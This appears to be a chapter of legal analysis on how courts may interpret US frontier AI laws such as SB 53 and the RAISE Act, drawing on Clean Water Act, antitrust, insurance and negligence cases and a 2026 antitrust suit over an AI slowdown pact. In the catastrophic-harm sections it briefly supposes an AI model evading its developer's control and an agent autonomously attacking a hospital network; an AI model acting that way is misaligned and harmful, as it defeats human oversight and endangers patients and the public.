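The Supreme Court's most relevant recent decision concerned sewage. The Clean Water Act requires a permit to discharge pollutants into federal waters. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that permits normally either limit particular pollutants or require practices that reduce pollution. The EPA had also started adding broader terms. San Francisco's permit, for example, prohibited discharges that "cause or contribute to" violations of water-quality standards, according to Dickinson Wright's *Supreme Court Limits EPA's Power Over NPDES Water Permits*.

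By five votes to four, the Court rejected permit terms that made San Francisco responsible for the quality of the water without stating what the city had to do (SCOTUSblog, *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*, 2025). Justice Samuel Alito called these terms "end-result" requirements. He wrote that a permit holder that "punctiliously follows every specific requirement" could still face "crushing penalties" (Daily Journal, *Supreme Court limits EPA authority over water quality standards*). The EPA was responsible for working out the necessary steps, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Rejects EPA Sewage Permits in San Francisco Win* (2025). The city won only part of its case, because the Court still allowed the EPA to require practices as well as numerical limits.

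A ban on unreasonable AI risk is also an end-result requirement, and developers will cite the decision to challenge any such ban. But it shouldn't defeat a ban that a legislature has clearly enacted, because the Court was interpreting the Clean Water Act, which allows the EPA to impose "limitations" and protects permit holders that obey their permits. Alito also relied on history. Before 1972, regulators had to trace dirty water back to whoever was responsible, which was difficult when several polluters shared a river, and Congress had replaced that system. None of the AI laws has that history or gives developers a permit that protects them.

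The decision matters more for regulators with general powers to write rules. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Commerce Department would be on safer legal ground requiring particular tests and security measures than a particular level of safety. Writing specific requirements takes staff and time, though. Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Limits EPA Clean Water Act Permitting Authority* (2025), another law firm analysis, notes that about a third of water-permit renewals were already backlogged and warns that the ruling may cause more delay. New York's AI office, which made its first full-time hire only in 2026, would struggle to write separate instructions for each new model.

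The enacted laws avoid much of this difficulty by making developers write down their own steps. The nearest environmental equivalent is the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study and describe the effects of major projects but doesn't forbid harmful ones. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), opponents of an 88-mile railway in Utah argued that the agency's report of more than 3,600 pages didn't adequately cover the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court ruled that the agency didn't have to analyse those separate projects and that judges should give agencies wide latitude over how much detail to include.

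A developer accused of publishing a framework with too little detail will ask for the same deference. A state judge should give it less, because the Court was deferring to a public agency with no financial stake in the railway, while a developer has an obvious interest in describing its safety practices vaguely. Under California's looser wording, even a sceptical judge may have to accept a brief description. New York requires detail, so the state would have a realistic chance of winning there if the developer named a safeguard without explaining how it worked.

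## Predicting how the interpretation will change over time: antitrust

The first rulings on a frontier AI law may be a poor guide to its meaning twenty years later. The Sherman Act of 1890 is a good American example of how much judges can change the meaning of a broad statute. Its first section prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court held in *Nash* that the act was clear enough to enforce. Congress has barely changed those words since, but courts have changed their effect on businesses several times.

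### From every restraint to unreasonable restraints

In *United States v. Trans-Missouri Freight Association* (1897), a group of western railways had agreed on common freight rates. They argued that the rates were reasonable and that the Sherman Act covered only unreasonable restraints of trade. Justice Rufus Peckham, writing for five of the nine justices, replied that Congress had banned "every" contract in restraint of trade, with no exception for reasonable ones. He also doubted that courts could work out what a reasonable railway rate was.

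A literal reading of the act would prohibit much ordinary business. A baker who promises a hotel all of Tuesday's bread has restrained trade, because nobody else can buy it. Peckham himself began to retreat from this reading the next year, when he wrote in *United States v. Joint Traffic Association* (1898) that the act didn't cover arrangements such as forming a partnership, or promising not to compete with someone who has just bought your business.

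The Court abandoned the literal reading in *Standard Oil v. United States* (1911), holding that section 1 condemns only agreements that unreasonably restrain trade (Leslie 2022, *Disapproval of Quick-Look Approval*). Justice John Marshall Harlan objected that his colleagues had inserted a word Congress had refused to add. The Court still broke up Standard Oil under the new reading.

A judge may soften SB 53 in the same way. The act requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so on a literal reading, a developer that finishes a promised test one day late violates the act. Courts will probably avoid punishing such trivial departures. They may not need to add a word to the statute to do this, because SB 53 ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, so a judge could impose a token amount.

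*Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918) gave the new test, known as the rule of reason, its classic form. A rule of the Chicago grain exchange fixed the price that members could pay, between the end of one day's trading and the start of the next, for grain on its way to the city. Justice Louis Brandeis pointed out that every agreement about trade restrains somebody, so he asked whether this one merely regulated competition, and perhaps promoted it, or suppressed it. To find out, a court should look at the nature of the business, the history and purpose of the restraint, and its actual or probable effects. The Court applied this test and upheld the exchange's rule.

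Brandeis's list is sensible, but he didn't say how much each item counts, so a company couldn't use it to predict whether its agreement was legal. Developers would have had the same difficulty with the four considerations in SB 1047, all "relevant but not conclusive", until courts had decided some cases.

### Fixed prohibitions, and the retreat from some of them

In the mid-1930s, major oil companies in the Midwest each chose one or more small refiners and bought their surplus petrol to stop it from pushing down prices. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court refused to consider the companies' argument that they had ended ruinous competition. It held that agreements to fix prices were illegal *per se*, meaning that proof of the agreement was enough and no court would ask whether the price was reasonable. The companies also pointed out that federal officials had known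 about the buying programmes. The Court answered that officials' knowledge or tacit approval gave no immunity, because Congress had set a procedure for approving such schemes and the companies hadn't used it.

Leslie quotes the Court's later explanation that per se treatment is for practices with a "pernicious effect on competition and lack of any redeeming virtue". By the late 1960s judges had applied it to many practices besides price fixing, including several kinds of agreement between manufacturers and their dealers. *Against the Sliding Scale* argues that the per se rule is really a standard that courts apply to a whole category at once. A merger ends competition between two companies more completely than price fixing does, but only price fixing is illegal per se, because mergers as a category may have benefits.

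In *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977), the Court began to undo the wider prohibitions. Sylvania, a minor television maker, let its dealers sell only from approved locations, and one of them wanted to open a shop in Sacramento. The Court had made such limits illegal per se ten years earlier, but it now overruled that decision. It reasoned that limiting competition among Sylvania's dealers might help Sylvania compete with larger brands, because dealers invest more in service when nearby dealers can't undercut them.

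In *Leegin v. PSKS* (2007), five justices overruled a 96-year-old rule that barred manufacturers from setting minimum retail prices. The case arose after a handbag maker stopped supplying a Texas shop that discounted its goods. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the Court treats the Sherman Act as a "common-law statute", whose application can change as economists learn more. The four dissenters thought nothing important had changed since Congress last considered the question.

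Orbach (2019), in *The Present New Antitrust Era*, divides antitrust history into a formative era to 1911, a first rule-of-reason era to 1935, a "fairness" era to 1975 and a second rule-of-reason era that began then. The first three lasted between 21 and 40 years. Frontier AI is changing too quickly for courts to take that long over a rule. Courts also have less freedom to rewrite the rules, because the AI statutes are far more detailed than the Sherman Act and legislators have shown that they will amend them. New York replaced the entire RAISE Act nine months after passing it, before any court had considered it.

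Judges will have more room to interpret the open phrases that remain, such as "reasonable under the circumstances", and ordinary negligence. If they follow the pattern in antitrust, they will turn a standard into a fixed prohibition only after seeing the same conduct many times and hearing no good excuse for it. Testing hacking agents in an environment connected to the public internet is a likely early candidate for such a prohibition. Courts are unlikely to fix a minimum number of weeks of testing before release, because the right number will differ from model to model.

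### How rule-of-reason cases end today

The Supreme Court now divides the rule of reason into steps, and the burden of proof moves between the parties:

1. The plaintiff must prove that the restraint substantially harms competition.
2. If the plaintiff does, the defendant must show that the restraint also benefits competition.
3. If the defendant does, the plaintiff must show that a less restrictive arrangement could achieve the same benefits.

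*Ohio v. American Express* (2018) ended at the first step. American Express barred shops from encouraging customers to use cards that charged shops lower fees, and the plaintiffs showed that its own fees to shops had risen. Five justices found this insufficient because a card company serves both shops and shoppers, and the plaintiffs hadn't shown harm to the two groups taken together. *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) reached the third step. College athletes challenged limits on education-related benefits such as postgraduate scholarships. The Court ruled for them unanimously because the trial judge had found that colleges could offer these benefits and still keep college sport distinct from professional sport.

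In *Alston* the Court didn't mention a fourth step, in which a court that has completed the first three weighs the remaining harm against the benefit. Carrier and Lemley (2025), in *Rule or Reason?*, call the resulting rule of reason "all rule and no reason". Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the fourth step still applies. The Ninth Circuit kept it in *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), and its decisions bind the federal trial courts in California, where most frontier developers are based.

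The disagreement has had little practical effect so far, because courts hardly ever reach the step of weighing harms against benefits. In *The Rule of Reason*, Carrier (2009) searched for every federal case between February 1999 and May 2009 in which a court entered a final judgment under the test, and found 222. The plaintiff lost at the first step in 215 (97%). Courts weighed harms against benefits in only five, usually in a cursory way. Defendants won all but one case, the federal government's suit against Visa and MasterCard for stopping their member banks from issuing rival cards.

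Carrier's earlier survey covered 495 cases from 1977 to 1999. Plaintiffs lost 84% of those at the first step, and courts balanced competitive harms against benefits in 20. An update to February 2021 found balancing in 1 of 180 cases. Carrier and Lemley apply the 97% figure to the whole modern era, but this is too high, since the two surveys together give about 88%.

An antitrust plaintiff's chance of getting something may be higher than the win rate in these counts, because Carrier counted only final judgments and left out settlements and cases in which a judge refused to dismiss the claim. If defendants had paid to settle another 100 cases over the same decade, plaintiffs would have recovered something in 101 of 322 cases, or 31%. He also couldn't count balancing by juries, and plaintiffs with very strong evidence may have been able to argue per se illegality instead. The surveys are still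 good evidence that an open standard can favour defendants heavily when the plaintiff has to prove a complicated economic effect before the defendant has to justify anything.

A ban on unreasonable AI risk could work out the same way. The state would first have to prove how much a model had increased the chance of a catastrophe, which is at least as hard as proving harm to a market. Many cases would probably end there, without a ruling on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. Judges would also look for shortcuts. In 98 of Carrier's 215 cases, courts relied at least partly on the defendant's lack of market power, since a company with little power over a market can't harm it much. In AI cases, courts might similarly reject any claim about a model no more capable than ones the public could already use.

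The state's first step is much easier under the publish-and-follow duties, because it has to prove only that the developer broke its own promise. In California design-defect cases, the manufacturer must justify its design under *Barker* once the plaintiff proves that the design caused the injury. Drafters who want an open standard to be enforceable should pay as much attention to who has to prove what as to the choice between "reasonable" and "unreasonable".

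### What antitrust has that AI law lacks

Antitrust lawyers can give fairly confident advice about a statute only a few lines long because courts have applied it so often. Carrier's surveys and the update contain 897 final judgments over about 44 years, or roughly 20 a year, excluding per se cases and settlements. The main duties in the frontier AI laws apply to only a handful of companies, and usually only one official in each state can enforce them. If California, New York and Illinois each took one case to final judgment every two years, they would need about 600 years to reach 897.

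The Justice Department and, since 1914, the FTC also bring similar antitrust cases year after year. They publish guidelines on how they analyse mergers, and courts often borrow from those guidelines. Their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors would be the most relevant to AI companies, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. In 2026 the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, urged the agencies to state that genuine AI research ventures are presumptively good for competition if they stay within reasonable limits. New York's new AI office could eventually publish comparable guidance on frameworks, but California has given no agency that job.

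Private plaintiffs bring many antitrust cases because a winner receives three times its losses, plus lawyers' fees. If an illegal agreement costs 10 million subscribers $5 each, they can recover $150 million for their $50 million in losses. That makes the case worth a law firm's time, even though no subscriber would sue over $5. Consumers increasingly sue without waiting for the government, according to Clifford Chance's *Antitrust Litigation Report* (2026). HBO Max subscribers, for example, sued to block Netflix's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery within days of its announcement. By comparison, people injured by a developer receive nothing from a penalty under SB 53.

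Smaller failures will produce more cases than catastrophes, which are rare. Employees may sue over retaliation, and Illinois's annual audits will show regulators how companies interpret their own promises, although an auditor's opinion doesn't bind a court. Most rulings on what a careful AI developer does will probably come from ordinary injury suits over chatbots, like those already pending against OpenAI. That could distort the law, because a judge who has learned from suicide cases what a company should notice in a user's conversations will have learned little about how to secure model weights or test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

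### Why safety didn't excuse the engineers

Developers that want more certainty about what reasonable care requires could agree on common precautions. Antitrust law limits such agreements, even when their motive is safety.

The ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers barred members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to design buildings and bridges cheaply and badly, endangering the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the rule of reason concerns a restraint's effect on competition, so a defendant can't justify one by arguing that "competition itself is unreasonable". Congress had already decided that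 competition generally gives buyers better and safer goods and services, and the society would have to persuade Congress that engineering was an exception. The Court repeated the point in *Alston*, when it rejected the argument that college sport's social value entitled it to special treatment.

Stevens still left room for safety arguments, since a defendant can show that a restraint makes a product better and so helps competition. Carrier describes *County of Tuolumne v. Sonora Community Hospital* (2001), in which a hospital's training requirements for caesarean sections shut out family doctors. The hospital had the whole local market. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the requirements harmed competition but still upheld them, because they protected the quality of patients' care and the plaintiffs had no alternative that would work as well without substantial extra cost.

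The hospital restricted who could perform one operation to make that operation safer, while the engineers restricted price competition in general because they thought it led to unsafe work. An agreement among developers that each will test for a particular kind of cyberattack resembles the hospital's policy, while an agreement to release new models less often because they think racing is dangerous is much closer to the engineers' code.

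Judges also have reason to be suspicious when competitors write safety standards together. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit feared competition from plastic. They recruited 230 people to join a fire-protection association and vote against approving plastic conduit in its model electrical code, which many governments adopted as law. The steel companies won the vote 394 to 390, but the Supreme Court upheld their liability under the Sherman Act.

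### The "pace the frontier" lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together and put more effort into safety. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in the Northern District of California.

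In *Buist v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs allege that these companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which made paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country and are asking for triple damages and an injunction. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the claim.

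The complaint is unusual because it rests almost entirely on public statements and press reports. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that it contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses and doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake; under *Professional Engineers*, it doesn't need to. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations between companies. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company didn't intend to wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs present this sequence as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. This is fairly weak evidence, since a company may ask for a waiver just out of caution.

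The companies' best early argument is probably that they never agreed to anything definite. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required antitrust plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and praising a rival's essay doesn't commit anyone to a particular delay. The plaintiffs can cite *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), in which the Court inferred an agreement among film distributors that had all received the same proposal, knew the others had received it, and then acted on it. Their strongest evidence may be a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Its value depends on whether the companies were discussing how to test models or when to release them.

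If the case gets past that stage, the plaintiffs will want the judge to treat the agreement as illegal per se, on the grounds that companies that jointly slow their products' improvement limit what buyers can get. The judge will more likely apply the rule of reason, since courts have little experience with agreements like this one. The plaintiffs would then have to prove that models improved more slowly because of the agreement, and put a dollar value on the difference. The $5 loss assumed in the earlier example would be very hard to prove. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model may become part of that dispute. The plaintiffs will probably say that Anthropic delayed because of the agreement, and Anthropic will say that it decided alone.

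The companies are unlikely to get an antitrust exemption soon. Republican Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there is "no world" in which he would support one. A Law360 headline reads *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports similar doubts from the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson. Most of the antitrust experts quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert thought *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents an agency from weighing safety against harm to competition at all.

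Two of those experts suggested seeking a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would help, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

### Building common practices without an illegal agreement

A developer's lawyers may therefore give advice that seems contradictory. In a negligence case, falling short of the industry's usual precautions is strong evidence of carelessness, so every company benefits from knowing what its competitors do. But if competitors discuss their precautions and then all do the same thing, evidence of this may help prove a conspiracy in an antitrust case.

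An industry custom can form without an agreement, which reduces the conflict with antitrust law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, so each company can read its competitors' precautions and decide alone whether to copy them. A court could treat the resulting similar precautions as industry practice, but a plaintiff would need more than the similarity to prove an agreement. Companies can also share technical information, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already do through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, to detect competitors copying their models (Bloomberg, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, 2026). Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

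One existing option is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. It requires courts to judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses if the companies notify the government. A project to develop better tests for dangerous capabilities could qualify, but a promise to slow each company's own research probably couldn't, because the act generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research.

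Companies that want a common limit on the pace of development would be safest asking a legislature to impose it. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust liability since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), and obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Voluntary commitments to the White House are riskier because, under *Socony-Vacuum*, officials' approval doesn't by itself make an agreement legal. The current promises to hire auditors and form safety teams carry little risk because they don't restrict what anyone sells, but a voluntary promise to delay new models would carry much more.

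Antitrust and negligence law sometimes discourage the same conduct. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls, so that no company would get ahead of the others. The carmakers settled without a trial. If AI developers agreed not to exceed a common level of safety testing, they could be liable under the Sherman Act, and a jury in an injury case could still decide that the level was too low.

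## Reading the definition of catastrophic harm: size, cause and foresight

Frontier AI laws define catastrophic harm at length and with exact figures, but judges will still have to decide which losses to add together, whether those losses came from one event, how far the developer contributed to them and how likely the losses must have seemed beforehand. Their job looks easier than that of antitrust judges, who have spent more than a century interpreting a phrase that Congress never defined.

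### The figures in the statutes

SB 1047, California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and the version of the RAISE Act that the New York State Legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" differently. *California SB 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" instead. The amended RAISE Act and Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* (the enacted text of SB 315) use the same figures as SB 53.

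| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Financial loss | Losses that count | Limited to a single incident? | Causal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | "Damage" | No | "Caused or materially enabled" |
| RAISE, June 2025 (repealed) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Damages to "rights in money or property" | No | "Caused or materially enabled" |
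| SB 53, amended RAISE and SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Damage to, or loss of, property | Yes | "Materially contribute" |

Some summaries get these details wrong. Gluck's comparison chart, for example, describes RAISE as covering models that act with "limited human intervention". That wording comes from an earlier print of the bill on the New York State Senate's website. The version the legislature passed required "no meaningful human intervention", which is harder for the state to prove. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the near-final bill, gives the casualty threshold in its synopsis as more than 50 deaths, although serious injuries also count.

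SB 1047's definition was the least precise of the three. It covered "mass casualties", a term emergency planners often use for any event that overwhelms local hospitals, which a dozen victims could do in a small town. The bill also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity, so a harm below every numerical threshold could still have qualified.

Under SB 53 and the laws modelled on it, a large enough loss isn't sufficient by itself. The incident must involve a model doing at least one of the following:

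- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

An AI trading system that loses $5 billion of its customers' savings through bad predictions does none of these things. The comparison with human crimes is also hard to apply, because murder and theft depend on what the person intended. A court could look for something like intent in the model, or it could ask whether the same acts would be crimes if a human did them deliberately. Judges will probably choose the second approach, since they have no accepted method for finding intent in software. Cyberattacks don't raise this problem, because the definition covers them whether or not they would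 be crimes.

A developer will sometimes want the harm to reach the threshold. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill from SB 315, a developer would not be liable for critical harms if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had met certain publication and safety-protocol requirements. The bill's threshold for critical harm is 100 people killed or seriously injured. A developer that met these conditions could therefore escape liability for an attack with 100 casualties but would have no protection under the bill for one with 99.

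### Which losses to add up

Cyberattacks mostly cause intangible losses. SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible", so erased databases and stolen trade secrets should count as property. Courts have already treated similar things this way. In *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that an internet domain name was property that someone could wrongfully take under California law.

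It is more doubtful that lost sales count. If hackers shut a factory for a month, the owner loses income but may still have every machine and file. Under RAISE's original phrase, "rights in money or property", the state had a better argument for counting such losses, though the owner would still have needed a right to the income. The amended act covers only damage to or loss of property. Developers can cite *Korea Supply*, the restitution case, in which the California Supreme Court treated a lost commission of more than $30 million as a mere expectancy. The case doesn't settle the question, but a California judge would probably exclude sales that the factory only hoped to make.

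Money spent on investigators is easier to include, because the victim no longer has it. The state can cite a case in which a doctors' group's diverted staff time counted as lost money or property under the Unfair Competition Law. Developers will reply that the attacker damaged the computers and the owner then chose to spend the money.

Counting people is simpler, though none of the three enacted laws defines "serious injury". A California judge might borrow from the state's Penal Code, whose definition of serious bodily injury includes concussion, broken bones and loss of consciousness. If so, a gas release that makes 51 people faint could meet the threshold without killing anyone. The state could also argue that severe psychological injuries count, because SB 53 uses "bodily injury" in its list of reportable incidents but "serious injury" in its definition of catastrophic risk. Deaths and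 injuries should count together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would be enough.

### One incident or many

SB 53 covers harm "arising from a single incident". A developer or the state might argue that this phrase limits only the property losses mentioned just before it. The state might do so to add up deaths from unrelated events. Courts often apply a qualifying phrase only to the nearest words. In *Barnhart v. Thomas* (2003), Justice Antonin Scalia gave the example of parents who tell a teenager not to throw a party or do anything else that damages the house. Throwing a party breaks that rule even if the house isn't damaged.

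A court will almost certainly read "single incident" in SB 53 as applying to harm to people as well as property. The words after that phrase list the dangerous things a model must do. If the phrase and its list applied only to property, any 51 deaths to which a model contributed would count, even if no weapon, cyberattack or loss of control was involved.

Deciding what counts as a single incident is harder, and large sums can depend on it, as in the insurance dispute over the World Trade Center. Larry Silverstein's companies had leased the buildings in July 2001 and arranged about $3.5 billion of insurance per "occurrence". On 11 September, hijackers flew planes into the two towers about a quarter of an hour apart. Silverstein claimed for two occurrences, worth about $7 billion, and the insurers argued that the coordinated attack was only one.

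Both sides won in part, because most insurers hadn't issued final policies and they had agreed to different wording. One form defined an occurrence as all losses from "one cause" or "one series of similar causes". In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance* (2003), the federal appeals court in New York held that the attacks were clearly a single occurrence under this definition. Another form didn't define the word, so the court let a jury decide what it meant. In December 2004, a jury found two occurrences for nine insurers that hadn't agreed to the definition. Silverstein could collect at most about $4.6 billion.

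SB 53 does not define "incident", and the insurance cases suggest judges in different states might read the word differently. In *Arthur A. Johnson Corp. v. Indemnity Insurance* (1959), heavy rain caused two walls protecting neighbouring buildings to break less than an hour apart, and New York's highest court counted two accidents. California courts tend to look for a common cause. In *EOTT Energy v. Storebrand* (1996), thieves had stolen diesel fuel from a company more than 600 times, and no single theft exceeded the insurance deductible. A California appeals court held that the thefts could be one occurrence if they were all part of a single scheme.

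These were disputes about contracts, and courts often resolve unclear insurance wording against the insurer. A judge applying SB 53 should pay more attention to the act's purpose of revealing large dangers, and the act calls for liberal construction. If one agent breaks into thousands of computers, the break-ins should therefore count as one incident. But if forty unrelated criminals each misuse the same model, a court would have to read "single" very broadly to combine their attacks. The state could argue that they all relied on the same weakness in the model's safeguards, but SB 53 ties the incident to what the model does, not to the flaw that let people misuse it.

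SB 1047 avoided part of this problem by expressly covering a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. Developers will point out that SB 53 has no such phrase. The comparison is weak evidence, as it was for the missing duty of care, because SB 1047 was a different bill. Still, a drafter who wants related attacks to count together should refer to a common cause or a series of similar causes, copying the wording that won the insurers' case.

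### Harm that happened and harm that someone risked

The figures in SB 53 mostly describe harm that might happen, so the duties to follow a framework and avoid misleading statements apply even if nobody has been hurt. Under the original RAISE Act, the state could also have acted over inadequate precautions "even if no critical harm has yet resulted", according to *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on an early version.

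Past harm matters more to the reporting duty. One of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Suppose an AI agent, acting on its own, attacks a hospital network. The attack could have killed hundreds of patients, but staff save all except 12. The state could argue that the risk materialised in the attack and that the 12 deaths are harm resulting from it. The developer could reply that the law defines the risk as one of more than 50 casualties, so it can't have materialised when only 12 people died.

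The developer has the better argument about those words. Two neighbouring categories, stolen model weights and loss of control, cover incidents that cause "death or bodily injury", with no minimum number, so the California Legislature knew how to include smaller disasters. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also records that late amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in actual harm. But if the hospital agent had escaped its developer's control, the developer would have to report it under the loss-of-control category after a single death.

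### Contributing to someone else's crime

When an attacker uses a model to do harm, developers will argue that the attacker caused the harm. SB 1047's phrase "materially enabled" gave some support to this argument, because to enable something usually means to make it possible. A developer could have argued that its model didn't enable an expert who would have succeeded anyway. An early draft of the bill addressed this more directly by covering harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Harm from an attack that took two weeks with the model instead of six months without it would have met that test.

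SB 53's "materially contribute" is easier for the state to prove, since several people can contribute to the same harm. California courts will probably interpret it using the *substantial factor* test from negligence law. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), a man with lung cancer had breathed asbestos from many companies' products, and nobody could tell which fibres had made him ill. The California Supreme Court held that it was enough to show that a company's product had been a substantial factor in adding to his risk. The product could be one of many factors, but its contribution had to be more than "infinitesimal" or "theoretical".

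California's standard jury instruction generally adds that conduct isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. Developers will want judges to read that limit into SB 53, and the state will argue that the legislature chose "contribute" to set a looser standard. If the judge accepts the limit, the developer can win by proving that the attacker could have done the same damage with a search engine.

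The definition already excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" elsewhere, but this exclusion is narrower than it sounds. If a model combines details from twenty scientific papers into one workable plan, the plan may not be public even though each detail is. A rival chatbot doesn't count as a public source either, because the California Legislature required a source "other than a foundation model".

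Negligence law doesn't automatically excuse someone because a criminal intervened. In *Kush v. Buffalo* (1983), teenagers working at a school stole chemicals from an unlocked storeroom and left them in bushes. An eight-year-old found them and was badly burned when they exploded. New York's highest court held the school authorities responsible because theft was what they should have guarded against. A developer that leaves its model weights poorly protected would be in a similar position if someone stole them. SB 53 supports the comparison because it lists a developer's "storage" of a model among the activities that can contribute to a catastrophe.

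The original RAISE Act gave developers more protection. A harm inflicted by an intervening human counted against the developer only if:

1. the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing it;
2. the human's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities;
3. a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

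The word "probable" could have undermined the ban on unreasonable risk. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone release a pathogen, the release would be foreseeable but hardly probable. The state would have answered that courts have long used "probable consequence" to mean little more than foreseeable. The New York State Legislature has since removed the whole clause that contained the word. The amended act still lets a large developer assert that somebody else "may be responsible" for a harm, but it doesn't make that a complete defence, and two parties can be responsible at once.

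Developers' best precedent in New York is probably *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001). Relatives of people shot with illegally obtained handguns sued the manufacturers for careless marketing. The state's highest court held that the manufacturers owed these victims no duty, partly because the guns passed through so many people before reaching the shooters. The comparison is weak for a developer that sells access to its own model, because it deals with the attacker directly, but stronger for a company that has published its model's weights.

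### What the Supreme Court requires for aiding a wrongdoer

Developers will also cite two unanimous Supreme Court decisions. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of one of 39 people killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law against knowingly giving substantial assistance to terrorists. The family alleged that the companies knew the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money but did too little to stop it. The Court ruled for the companies because they had treated the group like any other user and had not consciously taken part in the attack.

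In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico alleged that American gun manufacturers had helped dealers who illegally supplied its drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun manufacturers from most suits over crimes committed with their products, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had aided and abetted the illegal sales. The Court found Mexico's allegations too general because they didn't identify particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted. It was not enough that the manufacturers knew some dealers broke the law. The Court didn't decide whether the manufacturers had caused Mexico's losses.

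These decisions should matter less to SB 53 than developers will claim. Aiding-and-abetting liability holds a company responsible for another person's wrong as if it had taken part, so courts require a guilty state of mind. SB 53's phrase "materially contribute" describes a causal connection, without reference to what the developer knew or wanted. Neither decision binds a state court interpreting a state statute. The Court in *Taamneh* accepted that a supplier might aid an attack by selling a terrorist group sufficiently dangerous goods. A developer whose model writes working attack code at one person's request is closer to that supplier than to a platform that hosts everybody's videos.

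The decisions are more useful to developers if a state sues them under another law for assisting a customer's crime. The state would then need evidence of something like deliberate help, for example that a developer kept serving an account after its own staff had identified the user as an attacker.

### "Foreseeable and material"

SB 53 covers only risks that are both "foreseeable" and "material". Foreseeability is the easier condition for the state to meet, because courts don't usually require anyone to predict the details. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had forgotten his epilepsy medicine crashed through a poorly protected roadworks site, and a worker was severely burned by boiling liquid. New York's highest court upheld the contractor's liability because the contractor should have foreseen that a car might enter the site, even though it couldn't have predicted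 how. By the same reasoning, a developer that tests for AI-assisted cyberattacks would struggle to argue that an attack was unforeseeable just because the attacker used a new method.

The act does not define "material." The term's best-known interpretation comes from securities law. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company called Basic publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger, although it was. Shareholders who had sold before the merger became public sued the company. Basic argued that merger talks weren't material until the companies had agreed on a price and structure. The Supreme Court rejected that fixed rule and held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude.

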